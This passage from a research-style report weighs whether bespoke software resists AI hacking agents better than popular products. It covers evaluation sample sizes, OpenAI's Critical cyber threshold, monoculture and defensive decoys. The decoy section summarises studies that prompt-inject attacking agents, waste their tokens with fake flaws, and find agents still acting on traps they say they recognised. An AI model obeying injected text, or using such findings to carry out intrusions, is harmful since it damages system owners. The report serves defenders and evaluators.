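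A third version of the test could give the agent a thorough manual for the new framework. This would show how much of the missing product knowledge an agent can pick up at run time, which the experiments with hints on public software could not show. The results would still apply best to new software that resembles popular software, because a framework written for a test lacks the forgotten features and odd repairs that build up in a company's own system over 15 years.

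### How many tasks the comparison needs

Suppose the agent would succeed on 60% of all familiar targets like these and 40% of all new ones. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of tasks needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

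This rounds up to 95. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Smaller differences need far more tasks:

| Success on familiar targets | Success on new targets | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20 |
| 60% | 30% | 40 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |

The 15 flaws a side in SEC-bench's comparison would have been too few even for the first row.

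The formula is for two unrelated groups, but in a matched design each new target has a familiar partner. If the agent tends to succeed or fail on both targets in a pair, pairing reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose it solves both targets in 35% of pairs, only the familiar one in 25%, only the new one in 5%, and neither in the rest. The success rates are still 60% and 40%, but about 57 pairs are enough.

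Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding more. Ten targets with ten runs each produce 100 results, but these mostly show how reliably the agent beats those ten targets. They reveal much less about how it would do on others. With m tasks and k runs on each, the results are worth roughly this many independent tasks:

effective number = m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. It is 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and 1 if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. At ρ = 0.5, the 100 results give about as much precision as 18 independent tasks, and unlimited runs on the ten targets would raise that only to 20. Matching the precision of 95 independent tasks would take at least 48 different tasks, no matter how many times the agent attempted each.

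OpenAI's 20 recent V8 flaws are informative about V8, but they are weaker evidence about familiar software in general than one flaw in each of 20 products would be.

Conde and colleagues point out that agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a single run is rarely representative. They also suggest combining the findings from several runs, because real testers return to the same system and may find something new each time. When there are too few runs for a reliable significance test, they recommend also reporting the size of the difference, and they warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference. To compare familiar and new targets, an evaluator should average the runs on each target and then count each target once.

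The main obstacle is building new targets, not paying to run the agent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 95 runs would cost about $16,000. But if each new target took five months to build, one team would need almost 40 years to build 95. A single program should take far less time to build than a whole network, but the work is still expensive enough to explain why evaluators keep returning to public software. Several institutes could share the cost, though more people would then have to keep the targets secret.

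### What OpenAI's Critical threshold requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to the documents OpenAI published for Astra's release in September, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is finding zero-days and building working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

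The first condition requires evidence about many real products with strong defences. It also requires zero-days, which almost always rules out instance recall. But the systems don't have to be unfamiliar, so a model could qualify entirely on well-known browsers, operating systems and databases. In the second condition, "novel" describes the strategy, and the target could be as familiar as Windows. Many critical systems are bespoke, such as a bank's payment system, but the wording leaves open whether the evidence has to include any.

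This makes sense for a threshold meant to address harm to today's systems, because a model's familiarity with those systems is part of the danger. Other companies have made a similar choice. The Frontier Model Forum's summary includes thresholds from six companies, and none mentions software that a model could not have learned about in training.

OpenAI's evidence for Astra's rating came mostly from familiar software. The main expert tests covered one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, so OpenAI had to generalise from a few products to "many". The V8 benchmarks are indirect evidence for the first condition because they start from known flaws, although the two zero-days Astra found in the process are more direct evidence. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled what combination of evidence is enough. Rating Astra as Critical was a reasonable precaution, since missing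 a dangerous capability could do more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards, but the rating does not establish how Astra would do against hardened bespoke systems.

The results published with the later Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, have the same limitation. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox. It also helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These counts don't show what the model could do without people directing it. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, it completed 95% of the tasks on a benchmark that included the widely used products GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins. It also found 40.3% of the flaws in tests where it had no prior access to the source code.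 That figure would be more useful to owners of bespoke systems if the code was also missing from the model's training data.

A model below the Critical level can still threaten unfamiliar systems. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 had not reached Critical, noting that the models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The hotel chain's untested booking system is bespoke but weak, so that finding gives the chain little reassurance. OpenAI did rate GPT-5.6 Sol as High, the level below Critical, but neither judgment measures how often the model would succeed against software it had never seen.

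## What familiarity means for defenders

Owners have to choose software without waiting for a matched comparison. The hotel chain could replace its contractor's booking system with a popular product, and the ferry company could replace Larch with a framework it writes itself. If AI agents find familiar software easier to attack, the ferry company's option sounds sensible.

### The argument for bespoke systems

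The case for the plan has three premises:

1. An agent's success depends heavily on what the model learned about the product in training.
2. A bespoke system denies the agent that knowledge.
3. The agent cannot replace the knowledge cheaply during the attack.

Some attacks do depend on knowing the product. The agent that recognised Spring Boot from an error page finished in only six steps. But many break-ins don't require such knowledge. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the annual report of the UK's NCSC, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, require no software flaw. An attacker with an employee's password can log in to an in-house system as easily as to a popular product.

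Most bespoke systems only partly satisfy the second premise, because their developers build on common operating systems, databases and code libraries. Private code can also leak through a former contractor or a stolen laptop. If the ferry company's programmers write their framework with an AI assistant, the code may follow patterns that an attacker's model can easily predict, though none of the studies described so far tests this.

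The third premise is the weakest against the best current models. Without source code, GPT-6 Astra worked out what almost every file in SRE-Bench did. Expertise has also become much cheaper. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) revisits a set of capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier study at RAND, a US research institute. In that study, people with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These were puzzles, so the results are weak evidence of what it would cost to learn a large private system.

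Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by building on another model's earlier progress against the same target. The first attacker may therefore spend most of the time and money needed to learn a bespoke system, if the owner doesn't clean up properly afterwards. The premise is most plausible when outsiders can only send requests to a server, where the owner can see every experiment.

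Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need a fourth, which is that the bespoke system is about as well made as the popular one. Moving to a bespoke system lowers the agent's chance of success only if:

(S₁ − S₀, both on the popular product) > (S₀ on the bespoke system − S₀ on the popular product)

The left side is the advantage from familiarity, and the right side is how much weaker the bespoke system is. In the invented figures used earlier, the bespoke systems were so much weaker that switching to one would have raised the agent's chance of a successful attack from 30% to 50%.

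Most custom code is probably weaker, because it gets none of the outside review that Larch does. Repairs may also be slow if the contractor who understood the hotel chain's booking system has left. Clarke reports in *Claude Mythos a "warning shot" about AI risks, says top cybersecurity chief* that in April 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, listed poor-quality code and obsolete technology that nobody can patch among the things AI would expose.

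Popular software isn't always better checked than private software. Flaws in popular projects can survive for years, as the zero-days reported in *CyberGym* did, and a bank may check its payment code more thoroughly than volunteers check an open-source library.

### Secrecy as the only protection

Security engineers have long distrusted designs that are safe only while nobody knows them. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La Cryptographie militaire*. One was that the system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which engineers now apply far beyond ciphers, a system should stay secure when attackers know everything about its design except the keys.

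His reason was that an army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but needs months to replace a cipher machine or retrain every clerk. Similarly, the ferry company can quickly change a leaked password, but it can't rewrite its website every time a contractor leaves.

Owners who follow the principle can still keep their designs secret, and doing so can still help. They can test a design by imagining that all of it became public. Suppose the ferry company has an administration page with no password, at an address that only staff know. Anyone who read the published design could take control of the site. If the page also required a passkey (a login credential stored on a device), publication would save an attacker some searching but would not let anyone in.

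In the second case, secrecy adds cost, and its value depends on what the owner does with the extra time. Suppose an agent needs 10 hours to break into a system it knows well and 30 hours for one it has to learn. Suppose also that the owner's security team has a constant chance of noticing the attack, with an average wait of 20 hours. The agent finishes unnoticed with these probabilities:

familiar system: e^(−10/20) ≈ 61%

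unfamiliar system: e^(−30/20) ≈ 22%

Both figures would be 100% if nobody were watching. The hours are invented, and it is unsettled whether real agents can stay hidden that long. The NCSC thinks autonomous attacks by current models would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Secrecy also keeps out researchers who might have reported a flaw to the owner. Keeping a design private is worthwhile if the owner pays for the review those researchers would have done.

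### When everyone runs the same software

The best-known argument for diversity in software concerns society as a whole more than any one owner. In September 2003, a few weeks after the Blaster worm spread across Windows computers, Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*. They argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, like a region planted with one crop variety. A flaw in Windows exposed almost every desktop computer at once, and infected machines could attack the rest. A trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors released the paper, but the argument does not depend on who was to blame for Microsoft's dominance.

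Suppose 1,000 organisations run the same product, and each year there is a 2% chance that attackers exploit a new flaw in it everywhere. The expected number of victims is 20 a year. It would still be 20 if each organisation ran its own system, with an independent 2% chance of a break-in each year. But with the shared product, there are usually no victims and, about once in 50 years, there are 1,000, while with separate systems the number is usually close to 20.

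Now suppose the bespoke systems are weaker, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year. Expected victims rise to 50 a year, so every owner is worse off on average, but society avoids a year in which all 1,000 fail together. If those organisations are hospitals or power companies, a government might accept the higher average, though an individual owner has little reason to.

When all 1,000 organisations run the same software, a single patch can also protect them all. Diversity within one organisation can backfire. A company that runs three login systems needs experts in all three, and an attacker may only need to break the weakest. Organisations can also diversify without using bespoke software. If the 1,000 organisations divided themselves evenly among four well-maintained products, a flaw in one product could affect at most 250 of them.

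Systems that seem different may also share parts. A thousand custom websites that use the same image-reading library all inherit its flaws, and some of their owners may not know they use it.

AI agents affect the argument in two opposing ways. They make popular software more rewarding for attackers to target, because an exploit works in many places and public accounts of it can train later models. That strengthens the case for diversity, which Clark and colleagues also saw in 2010. But agents also make it easier to adapt an attack to each target. If 1,000 private systems contain the same few kinds of programming mistake, a single capable model could attack them one by one. Diversity would still keep one exploit from working on all of them, but an attacker could compromise them all with separate exploits.

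### Choosing what to run

An owner rarely faces a straight choice between popular and private software. Most systems fall between the two:

| | Maintained common product | Customised deployment of it | Fully bespoke system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model may already know | The product and its usual settings | The product, but not this arrangement | General techniques and any common parts |
| Who looks for flaws | The maker, outside researchers, attackers | The same people for the product, but only the owner and attackers for the changes | The owner and attackers |
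| Who repairs them | The maker, once the owner installs the patch | The maker and the owner | The owner, except in common parts |
| Reach of one flaw | Potentially every user | Every user whose changes don't block the attack | One organisation, except in common parts |

The advantage of the common product depends on installing patches quickly. In May 2025, the NCSC warned in *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. If attackers have a working exploit 12 hours after a patch comes out, an owner who installs every patch within 6 hours is never exposed to it, while one who patches once a week is exposed for three days on average.

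Fast patching isn't always enough. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a flaw four days before the official release that fixed it, so limiting exposure matters as much as patching quickly. If only ticket sales need to be public, the ferry company can put its staff pages on a private network, where most attackers can't reach a flaw in them even if it is unpatched.

Customisation can help or harm security, depending on what the owner changes. Turning off unused features, separating accounts and limiting connections make the setup less predictable and leave less to attack. Rewriting Larch's own code is riskier, because much of the original remains familiar to an attacker's model and the company must test each official patch against its own changes, which delays installation.

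Owners of bespoke software have a potential advantage that grows as AI improves, because they can give a defensive AI tool the source code, network plan and fault history, while an outside attacker starts with none of these. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* notes that such tools depend heavily on this context, but that deciding what an organisation can safely share with them remains a central question of risk management. An owner who sends the full design to an outside service for review gives up some of its secrecy.

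Some organisations that write their own code are trying to set up programmes to find its flaws with AI, according to *Frontier AI: managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, from New Zealand's NCSC. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's NCSC, said the British government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. He gave no count of flaws or false alarms, and finding flaws helps only if someone has time to fix them.

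For most organisations, the best of the three choices is probably a widely used, maintained product whose setup is private and carefully restricted. The owner still gets the maker's fixes, and the agent lacks a complete picture of the system. A fully bespoke system makes sense for an owner such as the bank, which can pay for continuous review and monitoring and has needs that no product meets. The hotel chain has neither the staff nor the unusual needs, and its system's obscurity is a poor substitute for review and monitoring.

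### Decoys for AI agents

Owners of common products can also place decoys where an agent familiar with the product is likely to look. A fake diagnostic feature on the Spring Boot site, for example, would probably have caught the agent, because its familiarity with Spring Boot would have led it there. Such a decoy, called a honeypot, has no legitimate use, so its owner can treat any contact with it as suspicious.

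*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, an early defence of this kind. Mantis offers a fake service with a deliberate weakness. When an agent exploits it, Mantis replies with a prompt injection, text written so that the agent's model will treat it as an instruction. Waiting for the exploit helps to confirm that the visitor is hostile, and the researchers found agents easier to manipulate once they had made some progress. But developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out, so newer designs often rely on believable fakes instead.

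*AgentTrap* (2026) tested a decoy that answers an agent's actions with a consistent series of false results. Across eight public penetration-testing agents, attacks on the real target succeeded in 95.8% of runs without the defence and 79.2% with it. In 18.8% of runs, the decoy also captured the key that the agent used to pay for its model. If each condition had 48 runs, which would fit these percentages, the 95% margin of error on the 17-point drop is about 13 points.

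Other decoys go into source code, where they look like flaws. An agent can flag a possible flaw using few tokens, but checking it takes many. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested this idea with a system called RedHerring. An agent running Qwen3.8-Flash confirmed 37.2% fewer real vulnerabilities when the code contained decoys, even though the researchers had warned it that there might be some. The decoys took up about 30% of the tokens it generated. The warning also lowered the number of flaws the agent found in code without decoys, apparently because it too readily doubted real ones. This result covers one model, and a stronger one might need fewer tokens to check suspected flaws. The owner's review tools would waste effort on the same decoys unless they had a list of them.

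An interactive decoy can be inexpensive to run. *AgentSnare* (2026) used about 134,000 tokens to trap an agent on one *CVE-Bench* task, which would cost $0.72 to $3.61 with leading commercial models. Handling 32 simultaneous attacks would cost $81 to $485 an hour. The researchers avoided these fees by running a small model on their own hardware.

Owners often fix a real weakness when they install a decoy, and the repair may account for most of the benefit credited to the decoy. *Optional Traps* (2026) therefore includes a version of its test system with the weakness fixed and no decoys, a control that few earlier studies used.

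Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth*, one attack agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included detection clues, compared with 19% without them. Popular honeypots are familiar software too, so a bespoke design may have a clear advantage here. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a honeypot that a defending model plans from the protected application's source code. Once the system confirms that a visitor is an attacker, it sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy, where a working exploit does no harm to the original. The same paper cites research in which agents kept acting on traps even after saying they had recognised them.

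### The NCSC's advice for 2027

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the NCSC's Peter Haigh published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It first advises organisations to disconnect from the internet whatever doesn't need to be there, know who owns the rest, and put it behind a corporate private network or a system that checks users' identities. It also advises them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, watch continuously for signs of a break-in, and be able to isolate and recover a compromised system while keeping essential services running.

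The advice is strictest about old systems. If an owner can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the NCSC wants it replaced or taken offline, and until then the owner should assume that attackers may already be inside. This would cover many neglected bespoke systems, but also an abandoned copy of a popular product. The remaining steps, such as passkeys, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents, also apply to both kinds of system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh acknowledged none of this was new, but said organisations now need to do it more urgently.

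Open-weight models add to the urgency because anyone can download and run them, users can remove their safeguards, and the developer can't cut off an attacker's access. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cited AISI's finding that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and concluded that open models would probably reach capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

AISI has published some of the evidence behind such estimates. It reports that on 70 narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of four to six months would put an equivalent open-weight model between January and March 2027.

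"During 2027" is a safer estimate, because the gap may be wider on long attacks than on narrow tasks. AISI limited each attempt at the narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used almost 30 times as many. GLM-5.2 did well on the narrow tasks but failed every FrontierCyber challenge.

The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The hotel chain may have accepted the risk of its untested booking system because few skilled people would spend a week learning how it worked, but an attacker with a capable open-weight model would only need to leave the model running.
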